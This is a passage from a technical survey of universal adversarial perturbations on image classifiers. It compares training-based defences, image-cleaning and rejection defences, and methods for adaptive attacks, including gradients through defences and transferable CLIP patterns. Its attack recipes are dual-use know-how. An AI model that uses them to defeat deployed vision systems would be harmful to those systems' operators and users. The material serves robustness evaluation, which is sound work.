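Two models can also have similar accuracy under a universal attack but differ greatly under a per-image attack. In the version in the table, each update moves every value of the shared perturbation by the full 8/255, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Shafahi and colleagues trained another version that updates the perturbation with Adam. The sign and Adam versions have 91.8% and 91.6% accuracy respectively under universal attack, but 17.2% and 2.57% under the 20-step per-image attack. The large sign steps probably help because they change the perturbation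 a lot from one batch to the next, so the network trains on a wider variety of patterns. A defender can monitor this during training by comparing the accuracy on each batch before and after updating the perturbation. The gap was clearly visible with sign steps but too small to see with plain gradient steps, which produced a weaker defence.

A weaker attack would have made the model in the table look slightly more robust. The 2017 DeepFool-based method reduced its accuracy only to 93.29%, almost the clean accuracy. The 1.51% certified universal accuracy of a related defence suggests that a proof may guarantee an accuracy far below 91.8%.

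Results on CIFAR-10 do not always hold for larger images. Shafahi and colleagues also propose a faster variant, which computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in the same pass and takes hardly longer than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 86.1% accuracy under universal attack, 5.7 points below the full method. On ImageNet, with the older network AlexNet and a budget of 10/255, the full method reached 42.0% and the faster variant 28.3%, although their clean accuracies were only about one point apart. Evaluators should therefore test a claim about a training method on the dataset for which the defender makes it.

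### Why training on stored patterns fails

Before universal adversarial training, two defences trained classifiers on patterns that the defender had already computed and stored. The first, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, used ten precomputed patterns. The second, by Perolat and colleagues, used fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. The defender computed one new pattern per epoch (a full pass through the training images), added it to a collection, and trained on patterns drawn at random from the whole collection.

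Mummadi and colleagues retested both defences on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network that had a clean accuracy of 93.25%. For the first defence, they computed ten patterns from 10,000 training images, trained for five epochs with equal weight on clean and perturbed images, and repeated the cycle five times with new patterns. For fictitious play, they trained for 45 epochs with a weight of 0.25 on the perturbed images. They measured the smallest perturbation budget at which a gradient-based universal attack caused a 75% error rate, and plotted it against clean accuracy. They did the same for standard and shared adversarial training at many settings.

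Every form of adversarial training in the comparison withstood larger universal perturbations than the two older defences did at the same clean accuracy. The older defences' results appear only as points in a plot. The undefended network failed at a perturbation size of 14.9/255, and standard adversarial training raised this to 28.1/255 at a clean accuracy of 92.16% and to 33.6/255 at 90.42%. The older defences were also slower to train, taking 3,118 seconds per epoch with precomputed patterns and 3,840 with fictitious play, compared with 189 for standard or shared adversarial training.

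Mummadi and colleagues think that the networks probably overfit to the stored patterns. With $m$ stored patterns $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ and weights $\theta$, the part of the training loss that concerns perturbed images is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_\theta(x+\delta_j,\,y)\big]$$

whereas an attacker who arrives after training looks for the worst of all patterns within the budget. A network can make the training loss small by learning to ignore the stored patterns, and nothing forces the loss under a new pattern to fall with it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and ten patterns span at most ten directions in that space.

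As fictitious play adds patterns, the weight of each one shrinks. By epoch 45 the newest pattern is one of 45. Perturbed images have a weight of 0.25 in the loss, so the newest pattern accounts for about 0.6% of it. The other 44 exploit weaknesses of earlier versions of the network, and training may have removed some of those weaknesses long before.

The result for fictitious play depended on the choice of attack. Mummadi and colleagues repeated the comparison at a fixed budget of 20/255 with the DeepFool-based attack, which the defender had also used to produce the training patterns. They report that shared adversarial training still beat fictitious play in this test, but no longer report that standard adversarial training did. A tester should therefore compute a new pattern from the finished weights, preferably with a different algorithm from the defender's, because replaying the training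 patterns only measures how well the network has learned them.

### Universal robustness at the expense of per-image robustness

Shared adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch, one for each group of images, instead of using stored patterns. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, groups of 64 gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than groups of eight or single images. At the same clean accuracy, the smallest harmful perturbation budget was about 5/255 larger than with standard adversarial training.

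That difference is small compared with the scatter in the measurements. When Mummadi and colleagues used standard adversarial training with equal weight on clean and perturbed images, training budgets of 18, 22 and 26/255 gave smallest harmful budgets of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8/255. On their ImageNet subset, training budgets of 6, 8 and 10/255 gave 23.9, 17.9 and 13.9/255, so measured robustness fell as the training budget rose. Some of this variation may be real, but a binary search that misses a harmful pattern at one step can produce the same jumps. The evidence that shared training is better comes from the whole set of runs, and a comparison between two single models could easily have gone the other way.

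Another problem with the largest values is that the perturbation can hide the object being classified. For the most robust CIFAR-10 models, the pattern needed to cause 75% errors was so strong that it completely hid a cat in a test image, and Mummadi and colleagues say that a person could not have classified the result either. A budget claim assumes that the perturbation leaves the true class recognizable, so an error is not evidence against the classifier when the perturbation is too strong for that.

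Shared training can also reduce per-image robustness compared with standard adversarial training. In the street-scene experiment described earlier, the shared model was more robust to universal attacks than the model with standard adversarial training, but less robust to per-image attacks. Both models had about the same accuracy on clean scenes. The shared model still withstood per-image perturbations about twice as large as the undefended network did.

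Mummadi and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that shared perturbations mostly add structure, so training on them gives a network little exposure to perturbations that erase existing edges. However, the two models also differed in their perturbation budget in training (30/255 for the shared one, 8/255 for the standard one), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing. It also tested networks that label every pixel, not classifiers. The CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues support the same conclusion for classification. Universal adversarial training beat multi-step training by 5.7 points under universal attack but lost to it by 28.6 points under the 20-step per-image attack, with a budget of 8/255 in both cases.

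### Procedural noise

Some universal patterns require no optimisation or access to the network. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* uses procedural noise, which computer graphics programs use to draw textures such as marble or clouds. Two kinds of this noise, Perlin and Gabor, each have four main parameters.

Perlin noise starts from a grid with a random direction at every grid point. The value $p(x,y)$ at a pixel is a smooth blend of the contributions from the four nearest grid points. The attack adds up $\Omega$ copies of this noise, each with twice the frequency of the one before, and passes the sum through a sine function to create sharp bands:

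$$S(x,y)=\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega}p\!\left(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x},\ \frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\right)\qquad\qquad G(x,y)=\sin\big(2\pi\phi\,S(x,y)\big)$$

The wavelengths $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set the size of the features, and $\phi$ sets the spacing of the bands. Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch over the image. Its parameters are the width of the patch, the spacing and angle of the stripes, and the number of stripe directions. The attacker scales either kind of noise to the budget and adds it to every image.

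The experiment tested 1,000 Perlin patterns, 1,000 Gabor patterns and 10,000 random noise patterns, all at 16/255, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. One of the five networks was a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training. In this method, some of the training perturbations come from other networks, so making the defended network's own gradients useless is not enough to protect it. The table gives error rates, which include the mistakes each network makes on clean images.

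| Network | Clean images | One Perlin pattern for all images | Any of the 1,000 Perlin patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| Same, with ensemble adversarial training | 20.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% |

The same pattern produced all the figures in the third column. It lowered the accuracy of the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 by 38.1 points and that of the adversarially trained version by 25.8, so adversarial training reduced the drop by about a third. The pattern may not be the worst one for the defended network. Its error rate of 73.2% on Inception v3 equals the highest of any Perlin pattern on that network, which suggests that the researchers picked it for its effect on Inception v3.

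The last column counts an image as fooled if at least one of the 1,000 patterns causes an error. This tests per-image robustness and shows that the defended network's accuracy at 16/255 is at most 20.6%. Together, 10,000 random patterns caused errors on only 37.5% of the images, so the large number of attempts does not explain the result.

Coarse patterns worked better on the adversarially trained network than on the undefended ones. For Gabor noise, the correlation between stripe spacing and error rate was at least 0.52 on every network and reached 0.90 on the adversarially trained one. The Perlin patterns that worked best on the undefended networks had fine bands, and adversarial training partly protected against those. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples* suggests that this is because gradient-based attacks produce mostly fine patterns, so adversarial training included few coarse ones.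 Tests of adversarially trained models should therefore include coarse patterns, either on their own or as starting points for a gradient attack.

Testers can also search for good parameters with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next parameters to try. On Inception v3, a search with 50 images and at most 100 trials found a Perlin pattern that gave an error rate of 71.4% on the 5,000 validation images. The search uses about 5,000 predictions and needs only the predicted labels. The gain over guessing was small, since about one in fifty random Perlin patterns did as well or nearly as well.

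Procedural noise is weaker than a gradient attack when gradients are informative. The best Perlin pattern left Inception v3 with 26.8% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 16/255, whereas the gradient attack of Shafahi and colleagues left it with 20.1% at the smaller limit of 10/255. Noise is most useful as a check for gradient masking that takes little compute.

### Training on shapes instead of textures

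Classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues proposed reducing this reliance with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which textures from unrelated paintings or patterns replace the original ones, so that only shape identifies the objects. Networks trained on it cope better with ordinary corruption such as blur and noise. A defender might hope that they also resist universal perturbations, which often look like textures.

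*Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2021) tested this with ResNet-50 networks and the standard gradient attack at 10/255.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 7.50% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 7.65% |
| Both | 74.59% | 8.33% |
| Vote of the three networks (average probability) | 76.02% | 20.37% |

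Training on shapes made almost no difference to how vulnerable the three single networks were to patterns computed on them directly. It did change which patterns worked. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet was the most resistant to patterns computed on the others, so a tester who used only transferred patterns would have overestimated its robustness. The attack computed the patterns from the validation images themselves, so the figures do not strictly apply to new images, but with 50,000 images the overfitting is probably slight.

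The vote of the three networks has a lowest accuracy of 20.37%, but this was measured only with patterns computed on single networks. Nobody attacked the vote itself, which averages the three networks' probabilities. An attacker can compute the gradient of that average and optimise one pattern against all three networks at once. Until a tester has done this, the apparent 12-point improvement may only reflect patterns transferring imperfectly from one network to the others.

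### Comparing defences with transferred patterns

Weng and colleagues compared the widest range of defences, all with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They computed twelve fixed patterns of 10/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50, one for each combination of six loss functions and two sets of training images, and added them to the inputs of eight defended versions. The table gives the lowest and highest fooling ratios among the twelve patterns.

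| Defence | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean budget 0.1 | 17.2% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean budget 0.5 | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training, max-pixel budget 0.5 | 12.9% | 16.9% |
| Adversarial training, max-pixel budget 1 | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 26.0% | 45.1% |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | 28.8% | 74.4% |
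| AugMix (training on mixtures of altered images) | 26.0% | 63.5% |
| Input cleaning (NRP) | 16.7% | 48.3% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models resist universal perturbations best, especially those trained with a max-pixel budget. The ranking is plausible, but the experiment does not test the robustness claims made for these models. The max-pixel budgets of 0.5 and 1 must be steps on the 0–255 scale, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a budget of 1 would allow any image to be changed into any other. The patterns, at 10/255, were therefore 10 to 20 times larger than the perturbations used in training, so even a fooling ratio of 90% would not have refuted a claim of robustness at 1/255. The mismatch can be larger for the models trained with Euclidean budgets, since a pattern of 10/255 can have a Euclidean length of about 15.

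Low fooling ratios do not establish robustness at 10/255 either, because the patterns came from an undefended network and can understate how vulnerable another model is. The direct attack described above lowered a Stylized-ImageNet network's accuracy from 60.18% to 7.65%, so it changed the label of at least 52.5% of the images. At the same budget, the best of the twelve transferred patterns changed the Stylized-ImageNet model's label for 45.1% of the images.

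The understatement could be much greater for adversarially trained models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and measured how well per-image perturbations of 16/255 transfer between some of them. Adversarially trained networks averaged 48.1% accuracy under perturbations computed on ordinary networks, but only 13.2% under those computed on other adversarially trained networks. This happened both within and between the two families of architectures. Shafahi and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR-10, where the universally trained network kept 90.0% accuracy under per-image perturbations from an ordinary network and 70.4% under those from the multi-step model.

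Neither experiment used universal patterns, but robust networks probably share weaknesses that a universal attack could also exploit. A tester who has to rely on transfer should therefore compute patterns on other robust models. A tester with access to the weights should test the claim by attacking the model directly at the perturbation budget used in training. A second direct attack at 10/255 separately measures how well the model withstands larger universal patterns.

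The input-cleaning result shows why a test needs several loss functions. NRP (neural representation purifier) is a network that tries to restore a perturbed image before it reaches the classifier. The two patterns that maximise activations inside the classifier, without regard to its output, were among the weakest on the undefended ResNet-50, with fooling ratios of about 78.5%. Against NRP they were by far the strongest, at 46.5% and 48.3%. The pattern with the best result on the undefended network, 94.8%, reached only 23.2% against NRP, so a test using that pattern alone would have missed half of the known damage. Weng and colleagues did not optimise any pattern through NRP, so an adaptive attack might reach a higher fooling ratio.

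They also report higher ratios for a second type of attack, such as 82.1% on one of the models trained on both ImageNet versions. In that attack, a generator network takes each image as input and produces a perturbation for it. Weng and colleagues call the attack universal because they use the same generator for all images, but the perturbations differ between images, so these figures count as per-image results.

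### Recent models, transformers and leaderboards

The RobustBench rankings for max-pixel and Euclidean budgets use per-image attacks and leave out universal ones. This omission doesn't affect the per-image claims the rankings are meant to check, but it means the rankings can't be used to identify the model that best resists universal perturbations. Given the results above, that model may well not be the top-ranked one.

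Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, also criticize many evaluations for paying too little attention to universal perturbations. They attacked seven self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and an ordinary supervised ResNet-50. None had undergone adversarial training. Under universal attacks, the best model, MoCoV3, lost 38% of its ImageNet accuracy, while the supervised model lost 50%. Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer made DINO more robust overall but MoCoV3 less robust, so the results don't support a general claim that transformers are safer.

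These losses are averages over several attacks, so they are a poor guide to the worst case. A 50% loss would leave the supervised model with about 38% accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, a direct attack on a ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy left it with 7.5%. Differences in budget may explain part of the gap, but a model that loses 38% on average could also do far worse under a single well-optimised pattern.

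Many recent robustness claims concern CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) with the embeddings of short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on the specific classes. Defenders make such zero-shot classifiers more robust by adversarially fine-tuning them on a smaller dataset. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes with ten-step PGD at 2/255 and tests on 16 datasets with five attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. All five compute a separate perturbation for each image.

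Strong universal attacks on CLIP do exist. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, compute one pattern that works on CLIP models the attacker has never had access to, and on larger systems built from them. The attack adjusts the pattern so that the embedding of each perturbed image becomes as different as possible from that of the clean image. To make the pattern transfer, it draws on a collection of up to 64 CLIP image encoders, but uses only a few at each step. It chooses those with the highest value of

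$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of how well encoder $i$ has resisted the pattern, $n_i$ is how often the attack has chosen it, and $n$ is the total number of choices. The first term favours encoders that the pattern does not yet fool, and the second favours those it has rarely tried.

A tester can use this method on a fine-tuned CLIP model, but two settings need to change. The standard budget of X-Transfer is 12/255, six times the 2/255 used in the fine-tuning above, so a successful attack at that size would not contradict a claim at 2/255. The objective also needs adjusting. A perturbed embedding can move far from the original and still be closest to the correct description, in which case the classifier makes no error. With $f$ for the image encoder, $t_k$ for the embedding of the description of class $k$, and "sim" for the similarity of two embeddings,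 a direct test should instead lower the margin

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t_y\big)-\max_{k\ne y}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t_k\big)$$

averaged over the images, with a floor just below zero so that images the pattern already fools stop influencing it. The descriptions are part of the classifier, so the tester has to use the same wording as the defender.

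## Testing defences that clean, repair or reject images

Some defences add parts to an existing classifier, such as a network that cleans the image, units that repair features inside the classifier, or a detector that sorts or rejects inputs. A pattern computed on the classifier alone may fail against such a system only because the attacker ignored the added parts. A published success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker accounted for the whole system.

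### The perturbation rectifying network

*Defense Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2018) places a small convolutional network, the perturbation rectifying network (PRN), in front of a classifier. The PRN takes an image and outputs a cleaned image of the same size. About half of the training images carry a universal perturbation. Training adjusts only the PRN, not the classifier's weights, so that the classifier gives each cleaned image the label it gave the original before any perturbation was added.

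A detector decides whether the classifier receives the cleaned image or the original, and never rejects an image. It subtracts the PRN's output from its input, converts the difference to greyscale and applies the discrete cosine transform, which breaks a picture down into coarse and fine waves. A support vector machine (a simple two-way classifier) then predicts from the strengths of these waves whether the image is perturbed. If it is, the classifier receives the cleaned image.

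Akhtar and colleagues tested the defence on CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet. For each network, they used the 2017 algorithm to compute 25 patterns with a max-pixel size of 10/255 and 25 with a Euclidean length of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale. Each pattern changed at least 80% of the undefended network's labels. They trained the defence on 20 patterns from each set of 25, plus synthetic mixtures of those 20, and tested it with the other five on 10,000 new images. They computed all the patterns against the undefended classifier, so the test assumed an attacker who knew nothing of the PRN or the detector.

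The published abstract gives a success rate of up to 96.4%, while the preprint gives 97.5%. To calculate this rate, the testers perturb each image with a probability of one half, measure the defended system's accuracy, and divide it by the classifier's accuracy on clean images. A system that got every perturbed image wrong would still score 50% if it lost no accuracy on clean images. Under the same assumption, a score of 96.4% means that accuracy on perturbed images is about 93% of clean accuracy.

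A second protocol uses only images that the classifier originally classified correctly, which makes the result easier to interpret. VGG-F scored 87.9% with max-pixel patterns. If all the errors were on perturbed images, the attack success rate was about 24%.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend keeping the PRN and the detector secret. They concede that an attacker who has the PRN can compute gradients through it and may find stronger attacks, but add that stronger perturbations are easier to detect. Detection is little help here, because a flagged image goes to the PRN. If the attacker's pattern still fools the classifier after cleaning, the attack works even when every image is flagged.

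### Selective feature regeneration

Borkar, Heide and Karam (2020), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, repair the signals inside the classifier. A convolutional filter computes weighted sums over small regions of its input. If a perturbation changes that input by $r$, the filter's output changes by some $e$ with

$$\lVert e\rVert_\infty \le \lVert W\rVert_1\,\lVert r\rVert_\infty$$

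where $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the sum of the filter's absolute weights. Filters with large weights can therefore pass on more of the perturbation. To check how much this matters, Borkar and colleagues removed the perturbation's effect from the half of CaffeNet's first-layer filters with the largest weights. Accuracy on 1,000 images rose from 10% to 56%, almost the clean accuracy of 58%.

In practice the perturbation is unknown, so the defence has to learn the repair. In up to six layers, a small trainable unit replaces the outputs of the most vulnerable half of the filters with corrected ones. These units are trained on clean and perturbed images with the ordinary classification loss, while the network's original weights stay fixed. The perturbed images use 2,000 synthetic patterns, made by mixing 25 that the 2017 algorithm produced.

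Most of the tests use patterns computed on undefended networks. Borkar and colleagues tested patterns from the 2017 algorithm in both norms and at larger budgets, patterns transferred between networks, and patterns from six newer attacks. They also transferred patterns from one defended network to another, which assumes an attacker who knows the type of defence but doesn't have the exact model. The table gives their results for CaffeNet as restoration accuracy, the same kind of relative score as above, measured on a set of images of which half are clean.

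| Pattern computed on undefended CaffeNet | No defence | PRN | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm, 10/255 | 59.6% | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| 2017 algorithm, 15/255 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.2% |
| 2017 algorithm, 25/255 | 51.9% | 52.6% | 85.4% |
| Fast Feature Fool | 64.5% | 72.9% | 94.1% |
| NAG (trained generator) | 67.0% | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Singular-vector attack | 81.5% | 73.2% | 91.4% |

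The PRN does well only against the attack it was trained on. Against NAG and the singular-vector attack, it scores lower than no defence. On VGG-16 it barely helps even against the 2017 algorithm, scoring 69.0% compared with 68.1% undefended. Feature regeneration does much better, but at its 84.0% against NAG, the classifier still loses about a third of its accuracy on perturbed images.

### Attacks that use the defence's gradients

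Borkar and colleagues also attacked both defences with full knowledge of their weights. No independent adaptive test of either seems to exist. On CaffeNet at 10/255, the 2017 algorithm reached a fooling ratio of 0.9 without a defence and 0.87 when it could compute gradients through the PRN. The PRN alone therefore gives almost no protection against an informed attacker. Borkar and colleagues do not mention the detector in this test, so the complete system of Akhtar and colleagues remains untested against such an attacker. If the detector flagged every image, though, the system would be no better than the PRN alone.

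The same attack reached a fooling ratio of at most 0.42 against feature regeneration after 600 passes over the images. That version of the defence had extra training on patterns computed against it, so the figure may not hold for a version without that training. The 2017 algorithm is also a weak attack.

The second informed test used a stronger gradient attack on ResNet-152 at 10/255. Accuracy was 73.1% with feature regeneration, 72.7% with shared adversarial training and 63.5% with standard adversarial training, so the two best defences are practically tied. Borkar and colleagues took the 72.7% figure from the original paper on shared adversarial training.

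Two results suggest that this attack was too weak. It reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 27.0%, while the attack of Shafahi and colleagues reduced the same architecture to 16.4% with the same budget. Fixed patterns from the undefended network also seem to do more damage than the informed attack. Feature regeneration on ResNet-152 had a restoration accuracy of 91.4% against the data-free attack G-UAP. With clean accuracy at 79%, that puts accuracy on perturbed images at about 65%, eight points below the informed result. The extra training may explain the gap, and running the G-UAP pattern on the retrained model would test this. The released code, *Selective feature regeneration*, covers three of the comparisons with precomputed patterns but not the informed attacks.

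A test with an informed attack can also overstate robustness if the attack is optimised to produce a chosen class rather than any error. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) repairs classifiers and then attacks them again. The average targeted success rate fell from 81.3% before the repair to 23.6% in the new attack, where it ranged from 5.8% to 40.9% across models. The paper concludes that the repaired models stay robust, but their accuracy under the new attack averaged 48.6%, and a pattern optimised to cause any error might lower it further.

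### How to run an adaptive test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. For a system with several parts, the tester runs the standard gradient attack with these additional steps:

1. Fix every part of the system, including thresholds and image sizes, and treat the whole as one function from raw pixels to final output.
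2. Compute the gradient of the loss back through every part. Where a step has no useful gradient, run the real step forwards and use the gradient of a smooth substitute backwards.
3. If the system is random, average the gradients over fresh random draws.
4. Measure the result with the real system, without any substitutes.

Some steps, such as rounding, JPEG compression and yes-or-no decisions, have no useful gradient. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses two substitutes for a cleaning step. The simpler one treats the step as if it returned its input unchanged, which is reasonable when the cleaned image looks much like the original. The other is a neural network trained to imitate the cleaning step.

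For a random system with settings $r$, the gradient of the standard attack becomes

$$g=\frac{1}{|B|\,m}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta \min\{L(h_{r_j}(x+\delta),\,y),\ \beta\}$$

where $h_r$ is the complete system and $m$ is the number of draws per image. Because a universal attack already averages over a batch, a separate draw for each image is often enough, and more draws only make the gradient steadier. A deterministic system needs no such averaging.

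The PRN's detector makes a yes-or-no choice between two routes. With $R$ for the PRN, $f$ for the classifier and $s$ for the detector's score, which is positive for "perturbed", a tester can replace the choice by a weight $w=1/(1+e^{-ks})$ and maximise

$$w\,L\big(f(R(x+\delta)),\,y\big)+(1-w)\,L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

A large $k$ approximates the real switch closely but leaves little gradient away from the threshold. The tester can instead maximise the smaller of the two losses, which produces a pattern that works on either route. If a detector rejects images, the attack needs a penalty that grows as the detector's score approaches the rejection threshold.

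These steps are only a starting point. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If the defender changes the system after a test, the tester has to redesign the attack.

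### Patterns that survive transformations

Rotating or shifting an image slightly is a simple form of cleaning, and Xu and Singh show how much stronger a universal perturbation becomes when the attacker averages over such changes while computing it. They considered attacks in which the pattern changes before it reaches the image, such as a sticker on a camera lens. Their algorithm draws 738 random transformations for each batch of images, averages the loss over them, and updates the pattern until enough of its transformed copies fool the classifier.

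The table shows results for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Each figure is the share of transformed copies of the pattern that still change more than 60% of the labels. The budget is a Euclidean length of 100, measured after the network rescales pixel values, so it is not directly comparable with 10/255.

| Transformation of the pattern | Ordinary pattern (2017 algorithm) | Simple averaging with gradient descent | Xu and Singh's algorithm |
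|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Shift up to 2 pixels each way | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Small rotation, shift, shear, scaling and change of brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

Without any transformation, the ordinary pattern is slightly stronger, with a fooling ratio of 95.5% against 91.3%. Under the combined transformation in the last row, its average fooling ratio falls to 13.6%, while the robust pattern's is 75.3%. A defender who tested only the ordinary pattern would therefore greatly overestimate the protection these small transformations give. Xu and Singh's algorithm took 118 minutes, compared with 32 for simple averaging, but it still did better, by 72.0% to 63.1%, when they limited both to the same time.

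A cleaner transforms the image and the pattern together. When Xu and Singh transformed both, the fooling ratio was 75.6% for the ordinary pattern and 91.7% for the robust one, a much smaller difference. They attribute the high figures to the network's difficulty with transformed images. A tester should therefore also transform clean images, to count how many labels change without any pattern.

The method needs transformations that have gradients, but training on a varied set of these can substitute for training on one that has none. Patterns trained on random changes of frequency content, shape and colour had a 73.3% success rate (by the measure in the table) under JPEG compression, which was not used in training. Patterns trained only on artificial fog had a 3.9% success rate under the same compression.

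Xu and Singh also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. On CIFAR-10, the average fooling ratio was 0.0% for ordinary patterns and 7.6% for robust ones. The transformations in this experiment were the small geometric and brightness changes described above, which do not imitate DiffPure. These low figures are therefore weak evidence that DiffPure would resist a pattern optimised through it. Räber and colleagues note that Lee and Kim later defeated DiffPure with per-image attacks.

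### Scoring a system that may reject an image

Tests of a system that can reject images should report how often it does so, as well as its accuracy. For example, a tester could run the system on 1,000 images, with and without a universal perturbation, and record both measures.

| Outcome | Clean images | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct label | 860 | 210 |
| Accepted, wrong label | 80 | 90 |
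| Rejected | 60 | 700 |

With the pattern, the system accepts 300 of the 1,000 images and mislabels 90 of them. These undetected errors are 9% of all the images and 30% of those accepted. A defender who counts every rejection as a success could report 91% robustness, although the system labels only 21% of the images correctly.

The main score should be the rate of undetected errors, reported with the share of clean images rejected, because a system that rejects every image makes no undetected errors. The share of perturbed images rejected also matters. If a person can check rejected images, rejections may only cause delay, but a system that must act at once fails on every image it rejects. An attacker may want either undetected errors or mass rejection. The perturbation that causes the most undetected errors probably isn't the one that causes the most rejections, so the test should optimise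 a separate perturbation for each goal.

The defender should fix the rejection threshold on separate clean images before the test. If the tester compares several thresholds, each needs a new pattern, because the attack depends on the threshold.

The detection rate reported by Akhtar and colleagues cannot replace these figures. Their detector was right on 98.5% of images for GoogLeNet with max-pixel patterns, on a test set that was half clean and half perturbed. If all its mistakes were false alarms, it flagged 3% of the clean images. In a service where one image in 1,000 is perturbed, that would mean about 30 false alarms for every real detection. False alarms do little harm with the PRN, where unnecessary cleaning lowered accuracy by only one or two percent, but they would do much more in a system that rejected flagged images.

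### Compression that resists strong attacks

Compressing an image discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. Räber and colleagues tested this defence on ImageNet with per-image attacks, compressing and decompressing each image before passing it to a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255. Hyperprior, HiFiC and CRDR are neural networks trained to compress images. HiFiC is a variant of Hyperprior trained for realism, so it fills in lost detail with plausible texture. CRDR has an adjustable realism setting.

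| Compressor | No attack | Attack ignores the compressor | Gradient through the compressor | Gradient through an imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 47.62% |

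Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. It seems immune to an attacker who uses its true gradient but has almost no robustness against one who substitutes the gradient of an imitation network. When Räber and colleagues used random noise instead, the attack did about as well as with the true gradient, so the true gradient carried no useful information. Against HiFiC and both settings of CRDR, the true gradient did more damage than the imitation network's, so a tester has to try both.

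High-realism CRDR kept some accuracy under every attack, but testing it with only ten attack steps overstated its robustness. On 5,000 images at 4/255, its accuracy fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. Doubling the steps from 200 to 400 lowered accuracy by less than one point, so more steps of the same kind would probably change little.

Räber and colleagues argue that this robustness comes from realism, not gradient masking. At 16/255 and 400 steps, accuracy with high-realism CRDR drops to 1.30%, as expected if the gradients are informative, while Hyperprior stays at 77.84%. Changing only CRDR's realism setting from low to high raises accuracy at 4/255 from 7.68% to 19.22%. Part of that gain comes from higher clean accuracy, but the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack also rises, from about 17% to 31%.

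Masking may still play some part. The loss around an attacked image varies about six times as much with either CRDR setting as with the classifier alone, which makes an attack harder to find. Higher realism does not add to this irregularity, but a better attack might still succeed. Räber and colleagues call for attacks designed against realistic compression, and they left out diffusion-based compressors, the most realistic kind, because these need so much computation. When they put CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, every model's accuracy fell.

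None of these experiments used universal perturbations, so a claim of robustness to them needs its own test, with the perturbations computed through the compressor. Borkar and colleagues did test JPEG compression against universal perturbations, but computed them without taking compression into account. Compression raised restoration accuracy from 69.1% to 83.0% on GoogLeNet but lowered it from 59.6% to 55.4% on CaffeNet.

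## Testing classifiers that carry per-image certificates

A certificate covers one image, in one norm, up to one perturbation size, so a tester knows exactly which claim to check. Because a single changed prediction within that size refutes a deterministic certificate, the test produces a list of images whose certificates failed rather than an average.

### How to look for a broken certificate

1. Before computing any pattern, get the defender's list of certified images, with the predicted label, the norm and the certified size for each.
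2. Run the deployed model on these images without a pattern and check that it gives the listed labels. Use the weights, preprocessing, number format, hardware and batch size that the model has in service.
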